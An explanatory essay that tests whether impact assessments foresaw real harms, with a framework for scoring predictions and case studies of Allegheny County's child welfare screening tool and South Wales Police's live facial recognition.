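# Did pre-deployment impact assessments predict the harms algorithms actually caused?

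## What impact assessments are and how their predictions can be checked

An impact assessment is a document that identifies the effects a project may have on people or their surroundings, normally before the project goes ahead. The practice began with the environment. Since the United States passed its National Environmental Policy Act at the end of 1969, federal agencies have had to write an "environmental impact statement" before major works such as dams and highways. Governments later began using impact assessments for privacy, equality and human rights, and from the late 2010s for algorithms, meaning software that scores people, ranks them or makes decisions about them. Technology companies now publish related documents about the risks of their AI models.

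All these documents predict risks, meaning damage that may happen. Courts, regulators, auditors or journalists have established that some of the systems later caused harm, or actual damage, so we can check whether the assessments predicted it.

### The documents and their readers

| Document | Who writes it, and when | Main readers | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) | In Canada, the federal department that will run an automated decision system, before launch; a questionnaire whose answers add up to a score | The department's managers, the public | Yes |
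| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | In the EU and Britain, the organisation responsible for a high-risk use of personal data, before that use begins | Its own managers, sometimes the data protection regulator | No |
| Equality impact assessment | A British public body, while it is deciding on a policy, to analyse the effect on groups that equality law protects | The officials or ministers who decide, later perhaps a judge | No general duty in England |
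| Model card | The developer of an AI model, at release; a short account of intended uses, limits and risks | People who may build on the model | No general duty |
| System card | An AI company, with a major model; a longer report on safety tests and known risks | Customers, researchers, the public | Mostly custom, though California passed a law in 2025 that demands a similar report from frontier developers |
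| Register entry | A government body, often when the system is already running; a standard form in a public list of algorithms | The public | Yes for British central government and American federal agencies, with exemptions |

As the last column shows, a DPIA normally stays in the organisation's files. When outsiders do read one, it is usually because a lawsuit or freedom-of-information request forced its release, which usually means someone already suspected a problem. The DPIAs available for study therefore over-represent systems with suspected problems.

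The documents also differ in what they describe. A DPIA covers one organisation's use of personal data, while a model card covers a model that may end up in many products its developer doesn't know about, so its authors have to guess at uses as well as effects. A register entry written two years after launch is hardly a prediction, although it can still leave out a harm that its authors had ample opportunity to notice.

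### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates the broadest new legal duty to assess impacts, but it does not yet bind anyone. It requires certain "deployers" (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". The duty covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their area of use, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

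Under the text that the AI Act Service Desk gives for *Article 27*, a deployer must describe, before first use:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

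The deployer then sends the completed form to the national market surveillance authority and updates it if the facts change. The word "specific" matters because only a specific warning can later turn out right or wrong.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare agency with an old scoring model may therefore have more than three years left. The official assessment form is also unfinished. The European Commission published a draft on 16 November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

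The public will see less of the assessment than the authority does. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex VIII*, public bodies that register their use of a high-risk system in the EU's database must submit summaries of the assessment's findings and of any DPIA, but the law does not require them to publish the full assessment.

The July amendment also lets a deployer simply refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA in the new assessment, or paste them in. The original text said that the new assessment should "complement" a DPIA. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, warned in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form that combines both assessments, makes the worry plausible. Its DPIA part opens with nine headings on whether the processing is necessary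 and proportionate. Most of them concern matters like legal basis, storage and accuracy, and one is called "Risks to people". Someone could fill in such a form conscientiously and still say little about what happens to a family when its benefit stops.

Another problem is that many of those who develop, sell or use high-risk systems do not know how to assess them systematically. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports this from interviews with providers, deployers and experts. Nobody can yet check an Article 27 assessment against events, so the evidence on whether assessments predict harm has to come from the older kinds of document.

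### Five verdicts and two scores

In a hypothetical case, a city council plans to use software that selects housing benefit claims for extra scrutiny. Before launch, its staff write an assessment that lists ten risks. When a harm is later discovered, or a predicted harm does not occur, comparing the assessment with what happened can lead to one of five verdicts.

- *Foreseen*: the document named the harm specifically enough for a reader to recognise it when it came. The staff wrote that the software might flag tenants with irregular wages more often than others, and auditors find that it did.
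- *Foreseen in general terms*: the document named only a broad category into which the harm falls. The staff wrote that the software "may be biased".
- *Missed*: the document covered the part of the system that did the harm and did not mention the harm. The staff described the flagging at length, but not that a flag would freeze payments for weeks and put tenants in arrears.
- *Out of scope*: the harm came from a part, use or version of the system that the document did not cover. A year later the housing department borrows the scores to decide whom to evict.
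- *Not borne out*: the document named a harm that later evidence does not show, or contradicts. The staff feared that officers would follow every flag blindly, and a study finds that they overruled half of them.

The distinction between a missed harm and one that was out of scope is partly about responsibility. Authors who overlooked information they had made a different mistake from authors whom nobody told about the evictions, though the difference doesn't matter to the evicted tenant.

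Suppose that over three years an auditor, a newspaper and a tribunal document a total of six harms, and that four of these each match a different warning on the list. The assessment predicted 4 of the 6 harms, or 67 percent, which statisticians call its recall. Of its ten warnings, 4 came true, or 40 percent, which they call its precision. Judging an assessment takes both figures, because an author can raise recall by listing every imaginable harm. A list of 200 risks might include all six harms, but only 6 of its 200 warnings would have come true, and the council would have little idea where to look.

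Vague wording raises both recall and precision. Suppose one of the six unfulfilled warnings was that hackers might steal claimants' bank details, and a cautious editor changes it to "problems with data may affect some claimants". Because the software runs on data, all six harms now fit that warning. Recall rises from 4 of 6 to 6 of 6, and precision from 4 of 10 to 5 of 10. If the editor rewrites all ten warnings this way, precision rises to 10 of 10, but the council cannot act on any of the warnings.

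Keeping a separate verdict for harms foreseen only in general terms prevents most of this inflation. After the first edit, four harms still count as foreseen, and the other two count as foreseen only in general terms. The boundary between the two verdicts is still a matter of judgement, but a reasonable test is whether an official who read the sentence before launch would have known what to change.

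### Why a low score may flatter or slander

The biggest difficulty is that a good warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, which makes the prediction look wrong. Suppose the staff warned that letters in English alone would confuse many tenants, so the council had the letters translated and no confusion followed. The warning would be counted among the six that did not come true. If two of those six harms were prevented this way, the staff were right about six risks out of ten, but the count credits them with only four. Yet they can't get credit for every predicted harm that didn't occur, since any author could then claim to have prevented anything. The best evidence is a dated record of the warning, a later design change that addressed it, and a check that then found no such harm.

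In the extreme case, the assessment persuades the council to drop the software altogether, so there is no harm to compare with its predictions. That may be the most valuable thing an assessment can do. Any collection of systems known to have caused harm therefore contains only systems that no assessment stopped. Researchers can use such a collection to learn what authors overlooked, but not to estimate how often assessments work.

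Harms are also recorded only where somebody looked. A tribunal hears a case only if a claimant appeals, and a newspaper needs a source. Suppose the council's software caused three more harms that nobody recorded. If none of the three was on the list, the true recall is 4 of 9, or 44 percent. If all three were, it is 7 of 9, or 78 percent, and precision rises to 7 of 10. The figure of 67 percent could therefore be well above or below the true recall. The errors are also systematic. An auditor who has the assessment will probably test for the risks it names, which makes foreseen harms easier to find than unforeseen ones. Harms to people who never learn that software flagged them are also easier to miss, because those people do not complain about the software.

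People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. A reader who knows that tenants fell into arrears will think an assessment's remark about delays obviously implied that they would. Hindsight also makes an omission look like negligence when it may have been an ordinary failure of imagination. One precaution is to judge an assessment by its original wording and by what its writers could have known at the time. Another is to look at the surrounding warnings, because a risk that turned out to matter may have been twenty-third in a list of thirty, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

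### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Even if all these problems were solved, an assessment might accurately measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argued that the "impacts" in an assessment are stand-ins for harms. An impact is something an organisation can measure in a standard way and answer for, whereas a harm happens to particular people and depends on their circumstances.

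Their clearest example comes from environmental practice. Specialists assess a factory's impact on a river by estimating the difference between the level of pollutants with the factory and the level without it. This doesn't measure the harm to people downstream, such as illness, crops they cannot eat, or the loss of a place to swim. Connecting the pollutant to these harms requires several experts, including a chemist to explain how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician to explain what it does to the body, and a psychologist to explain how exposed children later learn. If any of this expertise is missing, the assessment can be accurate about the river but leave out the harm to children.

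An assessment of the housing benefit software might similarly predict that the system will wrongly flag 5 percent of honest claimants (false positives), and that this rate will be the same for every ethnic group. Both predictions could prove exact without showing how much harm the errors caused, because the error rate counts every wrongly flagged claimant equally. A claimant with savings can wait out the check, while one without savings may lose their flat.

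Metcalf and colleagues accept that assessments must measure some stand-in for harm, because nobody can measure every consequence for every person in advance. They ask assessors to keep the measured impact as close as possible to the harm, and to let affected communities and several kinds of expert help decide what to measure. They also want a "forum", a body outside the project with the power to demand changes. Privacy assessments often lack one, because the agency that writes the assessment also judges whether it is adequate. Metcalf and colleagues base their argument on the history of assessment in other fields and on a reading of proposals for algorithms. They do not count how often the measured impact differs from the harm, which would require comparing assessments with outcomes.

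### What happened when people audited environmental forecasts

Environmental researchers have been making that sort of comparison since the 1980s. Paul Culhane described one of the more thorough attempts in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), and Culhane, Friesema and Beecher published a book on the subject, *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking*, the same year. American agencies had written 10,475 impact statements in about a decade. Culhane's team drew a random sample of 150, picked 29 whose projects had gone ahead, and found 1,105 forecasts in them. The team then visited the projects to check 239 forecast impacts against what had happened.

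The researchers first had to work out what the forecasts meant. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. One statement, on a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, said that the local schools had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students". Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from nearly 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been true whether the development brought no children or doubled its enrolment. They put such cases in a separate category, "within range of a vague forecast".

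| Result for the 239 forecast impacts | Number |
|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 |
| All other ratings, from arguably accurate to wrong in size or unanticipated | 95 |

About 27 percent of the forecasts were clearly good, 6 percent were clearly wrong, and nearly as many were too vague to be proved wrong as were rated good. Culhane deliberately called the forecasts "not inaccurate" rather than accurate. Some of the errors were severe. According to the statement for a Virginia subdivision next to a police firing range, "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, military police fired a few dozen stray bullets into the neighbouring houses and yards.

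For 29 percent of the impacts in the audit, the researchers found no adequate information about what had happened. Interviews with people who knew the projects turned up just one harmful effect that the assessments had not predicted at all. Dredging in Tacoma harbour had stirred up toxic material, which was discovered only because later studies had shown that the sediment was toxic. Agencies mostly kept their promises to reduce damage, and 22 of the 35 such promises in the sample got the top rating. In those cases, a predicted harm may well not have occurred because the prediction led the agency to prevent it.

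Later audits reported figures that look very different, largely because they counted differently. A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could check 488 of them. It found 383 accurate or nearly so, which is 79 percent of those checked but 44 percent of the full set. Australia's first national audit, published in 1991, included only numerical predictions that could be tested scientifically. Their average accuracy was also 44 percent, but this figure measures how close the predictions came to the actual impacts, not what share were correct. Average accuracy was 33 percent where the actual impact exceeded the forecast and 53 percent for the rest.

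*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the Australian and New Zealand professional body for the field, similarly reports that assessors rarely overlook an impact altogether but often get its size wrong, and that they avoid admitting uncertainty, partly because they want to look confident. The same may not hold for algorithms. Engineers at Paint Creek Dam in Ohio could test a forecast about oxygen in the reservoir against roughly monthly readings from 1975 onwards, but few public bodies keep comparable records of what their software does to people. The effects of a dam are also more familiar than those of a new kind of software. Finally, the American forecasts about controversial impacts scored worse than the rest, averaging 2.29 on a four-point scale against 2.80 for the whole sample, and nearly all the algorithmic harms that reach a court or a front page are controversial.

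## The Allegheny County child welfare screening tool

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million inhabitants. Few public bodies let outsiders study how their software affects people, but the county has given several research teams its records. It also commissioned an ethical analysis of the tool and published it with a reply in April 2017.

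### How the tool scores a family

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. For the remaining reports, most of which allege less severe neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to open an investigation. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they chose not to investigate 52 percent of these reports.

Screeners could already look up a family's past in a county database, but they had little time to read it and no rules for weighing what they found. The tool automates the reading and weighing. In *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) explained how they built the first version. They took 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, each linking one child to one report. They then added the histories of everyone named in the report: earlier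 contact with child protection, stays in the county jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and treatment for mental illness or addiction, including diagnoses. They tested more than 800 variables and kept 112, using a statistical cut-off that they called "rather arbitrary".

Much abuse goes unreported and deaths are too rare to model, so the developers trained the model to predict two events found in county records instead of abuse itself: a child entering foster care within two years of a report that the county investigated, and a new report within two years of one that it declined to investigate. Later versions predict only foster care. Both events are stand-ins for harm, in the sense that Metcalf and colleagues described, because they also depend on decisions by officials and by the people who report families.

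The tool ranks each child's estimated probability against those in the historical data and converts the rank into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 20 puts the child in the top 5 percent. Screeners see only one result for the whole household. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, illustrates this with a hypothetical family. A caller is worried about a 5-year-old, who scores 5. The child's siblings, aged 10 and 15, score 10 and 18. The screener sees a "high-risk" label for the family solely because of the 15-year-old's score.

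Under the rules the auditors examined, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. If nobody scores above 12 and all the children are at least 7, the tool recommends turning the report down. In all other cases the screener decides. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

The developers left race out of the model because including it barely improved accuracy. In their tests on past reports, Black children made up 51 percent of the group marked for mandatory investigation and 19 percent of the low-risk group. With race included, the figures were 56 and 15 percent. The developers warned that other variables, such as criminal records, would still carry some of the effect of race into the score.

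### What the ethical analysis predicted

The county asked Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley, to review the design. *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017) identified nine areas of concern. It appeared eight months after the launch, but it describes the tool in the future tense, and the developers report that the county used it to train staff before the launch. It therefore counts as a prediction. The county calls the review independent, but this is doubtful because the developers' report names both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the project contract.

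The right-hand column below comes from Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

| Concern | Why the reviewers thought it acceptable, or on what condition | What the county said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: people often cannot refuse to give the data, and the county reuses it for a new purpose | A call about a child gives a reason to look, and staff could already see the data | Nothing further; it did not consider this a relevant concern |
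| Use of records about relatives and other adults | The same reasons, but with rules for handling such records | Nothing further, for the same reasons |
| False positives and false negatives | Every method makes errors, and the tool makes fewer | Treat the score as extra information that never overrides professional judgement |
| Stigma for families labelled as risky | Existing practice also stigmatises families; training and restricted access would help | Show scores only to trained staff who need them |
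| Racial disparity in the underlying data | A high score leads to an inquiry that is meant to help | Monitor the results; change the rules on preliminary visits |
| Poorly trained staff | Acceptable if staff learn the tool's limits | Three hours of training and a written guide |
| Lack of effective help after an investigation | Better prediction might draw attention to poor services | Shared the concern, but put finding the right children to investigate first |
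| Lack of monitoring | Acceptable if the county commits to it | Two outside evaluations, weekly reports and a review of the model within a year |
| Cuts to staff or budgets | Acceptable only with adequate resources | No specific promise |

The reviewers discussed race in the most detail. They wrote that police stop young Black men more often and so find more offences among them, and that software trained on the resulting arrests then rates young Black men as riskier. They accepted that child welfare records might contain a similar bias, but thought the consequences would differ because a high score would lead to a home visit that could correct the error, and to help for a family that needed it.

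This argument depends on what an investigation is like for the family. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that investigations have "some potentially deleterious effects on families". Some investigations end with a court removing a child. The analysis contained no evidence about how families in Allegheny County experienced investigations.

The county's change to preliminary visits also followed the reviewers' advice less closely than it appeared to. Staff previously had to make such a visit before turning down any report involving a child under seven. The reviewers cited research suggesting that these compulsory visits reduced racial disparities. The county limited the age requirement to children three and under and added other triggers, such as a fourth report within two years. Staff could still visit in any other case, but they no longer had to for many children aged four to six.

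### Is it enough to beat existing practice?

The main reason Dare and Gambrill gave for approving the tool was that its errors mattered only in comparison with those of the alternatives. If the county rejected it, screeners would keep making these decisions with errors and biases of their own. A more accurate tool would mean that fewer families faced needless investigations and fewer children stayed in danger. The reviewers thought that *not* using the most accurate method would itself raise "significant ethical issues", and the county quoted this with approval.

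Rejecting a tool can also hurt people. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff used to turn down 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and investigate 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The developers' report puts both figures at about a quarter. In that report, however, the model defines which cases were high-risk, so the figures show how often staff disagreed with the model, and those disagreements were staff errors only if the model was right.

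The comparison also depends on what the tool and the screeners are each assessing. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the staff did. It also concluded, from observations and interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors, that the staff were aiming at different outcomes. The developers had built the tool to estimate risk over two years because screeners were already concentrating on the immediate allegation.

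Early results were weaker than the reviewers' confidence suggested. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince evaluated the first version for the county in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of their findings, decisions to investigate became more accurate, decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, and the overall rate of investigation did not fall. Part of the gain faded with time, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023). A software fault also gave screeners wrong scores for some reports until December 2017. The ethical analysis had discussed prediction errors, but not the possibility that the software would miscalculate the scores.

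*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. A missed case, in this study, is a report that staff turned down, followed within six months by a child from that household entering foster care. After the tool's launch, missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children.

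The share of reports that led to an investigation but no foster care placement within six months also fell slightly, from 43 to 41 percent for reports involving Black children and from 37 to 36 percent for those involving white children. The share rose among the highest-risk reports, as expected when a high score makes an investigation the default. Some of these investigations may still have helped the family, so not all of them were mistakes. The share also rose for abuse reports, which the county always investigates, so a general trend probably does not explain the overall decline.

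These results support the comparative argument, though the gains are modest. Neither the results nor the argument addresses whether a fairer version of the tool could have been just as accurate.

### Did the racial gap widen?

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made with the tool, the decisions they made before its launch, and a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

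| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone, hypothetical, same period | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Used alone, the tool would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the one that occurred. Staff narrowed the gap by looking at the whole case and allowing for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. Supervisors overrode the default for 21 percent of the children marked for mandatory investigation. The estimate for the tool alone calls for some caution, because the county never intended to use it that way and because the estimate uses a threshold of 15, which produces a larger gap than nearly all the others the researchers tried. Still, the gap was smaller with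 staff involved at every threshold they tested.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. They measured how much the rate of investigation changed after August 2016 for reports involving Black children, and subtracted the change for reports involving only white children. This isolates the effect of the tool if nothing else affected the two rates differently at the same time. The gap between the two rates had been 10.9 percentage points, and it shrank by 3.3 points, or about a third. Among the highest-risk reports, it shrank by 6 points.

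The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed by 1.7 points, or about half. The researchers used abuse reports as the comparison group for this estimate because the tool could not affect whether the county investigated them. The result was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent. The gap in investigations partly reopened in later years, although the reduction lasted among the highest-risk reports.

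Both studies found that the gap narrowed, but they differ on how. In Cheng and colleagues' figures, the county investigated a larger share of both Black and white children, and the share rose faster for white children. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' simplest comparison, the rate for white families barely changed and the rate for Black families fell by about 4 points. The first study counts children and goes back only to 2015, while the second counts reports and goes back to 2010, which may explain the difference. How the gap narrowed matters to Black families, because investigating more white families narrows it without reducing investigations of Black families. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," Logan Stapleton, a lead author of the first study, said in an article published by the Pulitzer Center.

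A randomised trial of a risk score at another agency found effects in the same direction as the 2026 study. Grimon and Mills found that giving staff access to the score reduced both children's hospital admissions for injuries and racial disparities. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4 percent of the children there were Black. *Better Together?* (2025), a later version of the trial paper, acknowledges that the trial belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, so it is not fully independent evidence either. Eiermann warns in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that studies of single jurisdictions may not apply elsewhere.

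There is fairly good evidence that the tool did not widen the racial gap in Allegheny County, and moderate evidence that it narrowed it. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the default investigation for high scores. The county had promised that the score would never override professional judgement, but this default limits that judgement more than any other part of the system.

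### Disability, old records and the household score

The ACLU and HRDAG auditors obtained the model's weights and records of reports from 2010 to 2014. They studied a version that the county was using when it released the data in 2021. That version used data on whether the alleged victim or the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural health services, which treat mental illness and addiction, and how recently a parent had done so. The auditors compared people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator was marked as having used these services, and those with the marker scored 0 to 3 points higher. Because the data came from public services, a parent who paid for private treatment would probably not have been marked.

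Some of the model's markers are permanent, and parents can do nothing to remove them. One shows whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, even if the case did not end in a conviction. It applied to 65 percent of reports on households with at least one Black member and 40 percent of reports on other households. The juvenile probation marker applied to 27 and 9 percent, respectively.

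Using the highest score in the household made the disparity larger. When the auditors scored children individually, most scores were about equally common for Black and non-Black families. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households fell into the high-risk group, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

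The auditors then retrained the model without some of these data. They measured accuracy by how often the model ranked a child who later entered foster care above one who did not. The original model did so 73.9 percent of the time, and the versions without the juvenile probation data and without the permanent markers each did so 73.7 percent of the time. Removing the behavioural health data made a similarly small difference. The county could therefore have had almost the same accuracy without these data. Dare and Gambrill had compared the tool with human screeners and older checklists, so their argument could justify using a model without justifying the choice of this particular one.

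These findings concern scores calculated from historical records and do not show how many families the county investigated because of a disability. The Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, from March 2023, describes the best-known individual case, that of Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to hospital after she stopped feeding, and officials placed her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. The county would not disclose whether the tool had scored the family or what the score was, so the case does not show whether the tool influenced the investigation. The child was dehydrated and malnourished, so staff might have investigated anyway.

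The county defended using the data, saying that they help predict outcomes and that disabled parents may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, a disability researcher at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that no evidence shows that disabled people harm their children at higher rates. Both could be right, because the model predicts foster care, not abuse. A 2012 federal report found that parents with psychiatric or intellectual disabilities lost custody as much as 80 percent of the time. If prejudice explains some of those removals, a model trained on removals will learn to treat disability as a risk.

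The Associated Press also reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups. That inquiry was open in March 2023. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, a later account that links to material from November 2024, gives no outcome for the inquiry. It also lists race among the tool's inputs, which conflicts with the developers' reports.

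Dare and Gambrill did not mention disability in their analysis. They wrote that stigma often falls on people who already face social disapproval, which could generously be read as a general warning, but that sentence gave officials no reason to examine the mental health variables. The first version of the tool already used behavioural health diagnoses and a federal disability benefit, so later changes do not explain the omission. The developers listed both variables in their report, which the county published in the same month as the analysis.

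That list also included the permanent markers. The reviewers described how the tool would show the highest score in the household, but treated this as a technical detail rather than a decision about whom to investigate.

### Verdicts

In the table, a risk that none of these studies measured counts as not borne out, because the later evidence does not show it.

| Risk or harm | What later evidence shows | Verdict |
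|---|---|---|
| Scoring people from data that they could not withhold | Part of the design from the start | Foreseen |
| Using relatives' records against a family | Other household members' records, even old ones, can raise the score | Foreseen |
| Flagging families wrongly | Continued, at a slightly lower rate overall than before the tool | Foreseen |
| Higher scores for Black families | 33 percent of Black households in the high-risk group, against 20 percent of others | Foreseen |
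| A wider racial gap in investigations | The gap narrowed, though it partly reopened | Not borne out |
| Staff trusting the score too much | Supervisors overrode 21 percent of mandatory investigations | Not borne out |
| Stigma caused by the score | Not measured | Not borne out |
| Cuts to staff or budgets because of the tool | Not measured | Not borne out |
| Higher scores for people who used mental health services, including disabled parents | Up to 3 extra points out of 20; effect on investigations unknown | Missed |
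| Records that count against a family permanently | Jail and juvenile probation markers never expire | Missed |
| One child's score deciding the label for a whole household | Raised scores generally, and more for Black households | Missed |

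## Facial recognition by South Wales Police

In May 2017, South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition, in which software looks for wanted people among the faces that pass a camera. The force dismissed race and sex in a few words, whereas the reviewers in Allegheny County had discussed race in more detail than anything else. The force's failure to look further was one of the reasons it lost a case in the Court of Appeal.

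British police use facial recognition in three ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others:

- *Live*: cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people.
- *Retrospective*: after a crime, an officer takes a still image, for example from a doorbell camera, and searches for the face in a database.
- *Officer-initiated*: an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches at once, much as US immigration officers do with a face-scanning app.

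### How live recognition works

South Wales Police's live facial recognition system used NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, Court of Appeal, 2020).

1. Officers compile a watchlist, mostly from photographs of people in custody. The force's lists typically held 400 to 800 people. The software converts each face into a set of measurements called a template.
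2. Cameras on a van or pole film everyone who passes, and the software makes a template of each face it detects.
3. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist and gives each pair of faces a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches a threshold, which the police can change, the software raises an alert.
5. An officer compares the two images. If they seem to match, colleagues nearby may question, search or arrest the person.

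Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer wanted people but produces more false alerts. On Queen Street in Cardiff on 21 December 2017, the system raised ten alerts in eight hours. Eight were correct, and police made two arrests.

The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police. The software deletes those people's facial templates immediately, but the force keeps the video for 31 days.

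### What the force wrote, and when

The force's first three assessments covered the live trial. Years later, an assessment by South Wales Police and Gwent Police (2024) covered searches from officers' phones, and their *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2025) covered retrospective searches.

| Document | Completed | System |
|---|---|---|
| Equality impact assessment | April 2017 | Live |
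| Privacy impact assessment | February 2018 | Live |
| DPIA | October 2018 | Live |
| Joint DPIA with Gwent Police | November 2024 | Officer-initiated |
| Joint DPIA with Gwent Police | April 2025 | Retrospective |

Only the equality assessment preceded the trial. The force wrote its privacy assessment nine months after the launch and its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 17 months after the launch, so the DPIA can count as a prediction only for later deployments.

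Staff had to state on the equality assessment form whether the system "could have a differential impact" by race or sex. According to the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), the written case against the force, they answered that it could not, because the software "does not define race" or sex. They therefore decided that a full assessment was unnecessary. Their reason rules out only direct discrimination, such as setting the cameras to look for Black people. Software that does not record race can still mistake Black people for wanted suspects more often than it does white people, which would be indirect discrimination.

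By November 2018 the force had accepted that accuracy can differ between groups. Its operating procedure advised against putting children on watchlists because the system was less accurate on "immature faces". The force did not revise the equality assessment.

In the DPIA, the force wrote that people might see the technology as intrusive, and that it intended to process "as many individuals as possible". It described how long it would keep their data and concluded that its plans respected the right to private life. Its lawyers nevertheless argued in court that only people on the watchlist had their personal data processed, since police could not name anyone else. The Divisional Court, which heard the case first, rejected this in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). A template distinguishes one person from everyone else, so it is personal data even if nobody knows the person's name.

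### What the Court of Appeal decided

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on Queen Street that December and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. His legal challenge to the police's use of facial recognition failed in the Divisional Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

The first concerned privacy. Police may interfere with private life only under rules clear enough to limit their discretion, but the force's policies let officers decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The privacy assessment allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) left this category out. The force's only written statement about locations was that it had used the system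 at "all event types".

This also made the DPIA deficient. The law requires a DPIA to assess the risks to people's rights and set out measures to address those risks. Because the force had wrongly concluded that its plans respected privacy rights, it had neither assessed the risks of giving officers so much discretion nor planned safeguards against them. The judges rejected the complaint that the DPIA ignored people who were not on the watchlist. Lawyers for the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, also argued that the DPIA failed to address racial and gender bias. The judges did not rule on that point because it fell outside the grounds of appeal.

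The force had also breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that facial recognition can make more errors for groups that are poorly represented in its training images. He could not say whether this applied to the force's software, because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The Divisional Court had thought the complaint unrealistic, since the force had no specific reason to suspect this software of bias. The appeal judges disagreed, because the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they don't yet know about.

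The force had tried to answer the charge of bias with an analysis by one of its constables. He reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and found that 98.5 percent of the false alerts involved white people. He reported seeing no bias. The judges pointed out that he did not know how many people of each race had passed the cameras.

The same false alerts could reflect bias in either direction, depending on how many people in the crowd were not white. The constable's percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white people and 3 for everyone else. In a hypothetical crowd of 100,000, if 500 people were not white, 0.6 percent of them set off a false alert, about three times the white rate. If 5,000 were not white, their rate was 0.06 percent, less than a third of the white rate.

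The force also argued that an officer checks each alert. The judges replied that humans make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that this check did not excuse the force from finding out whether its software was biased.

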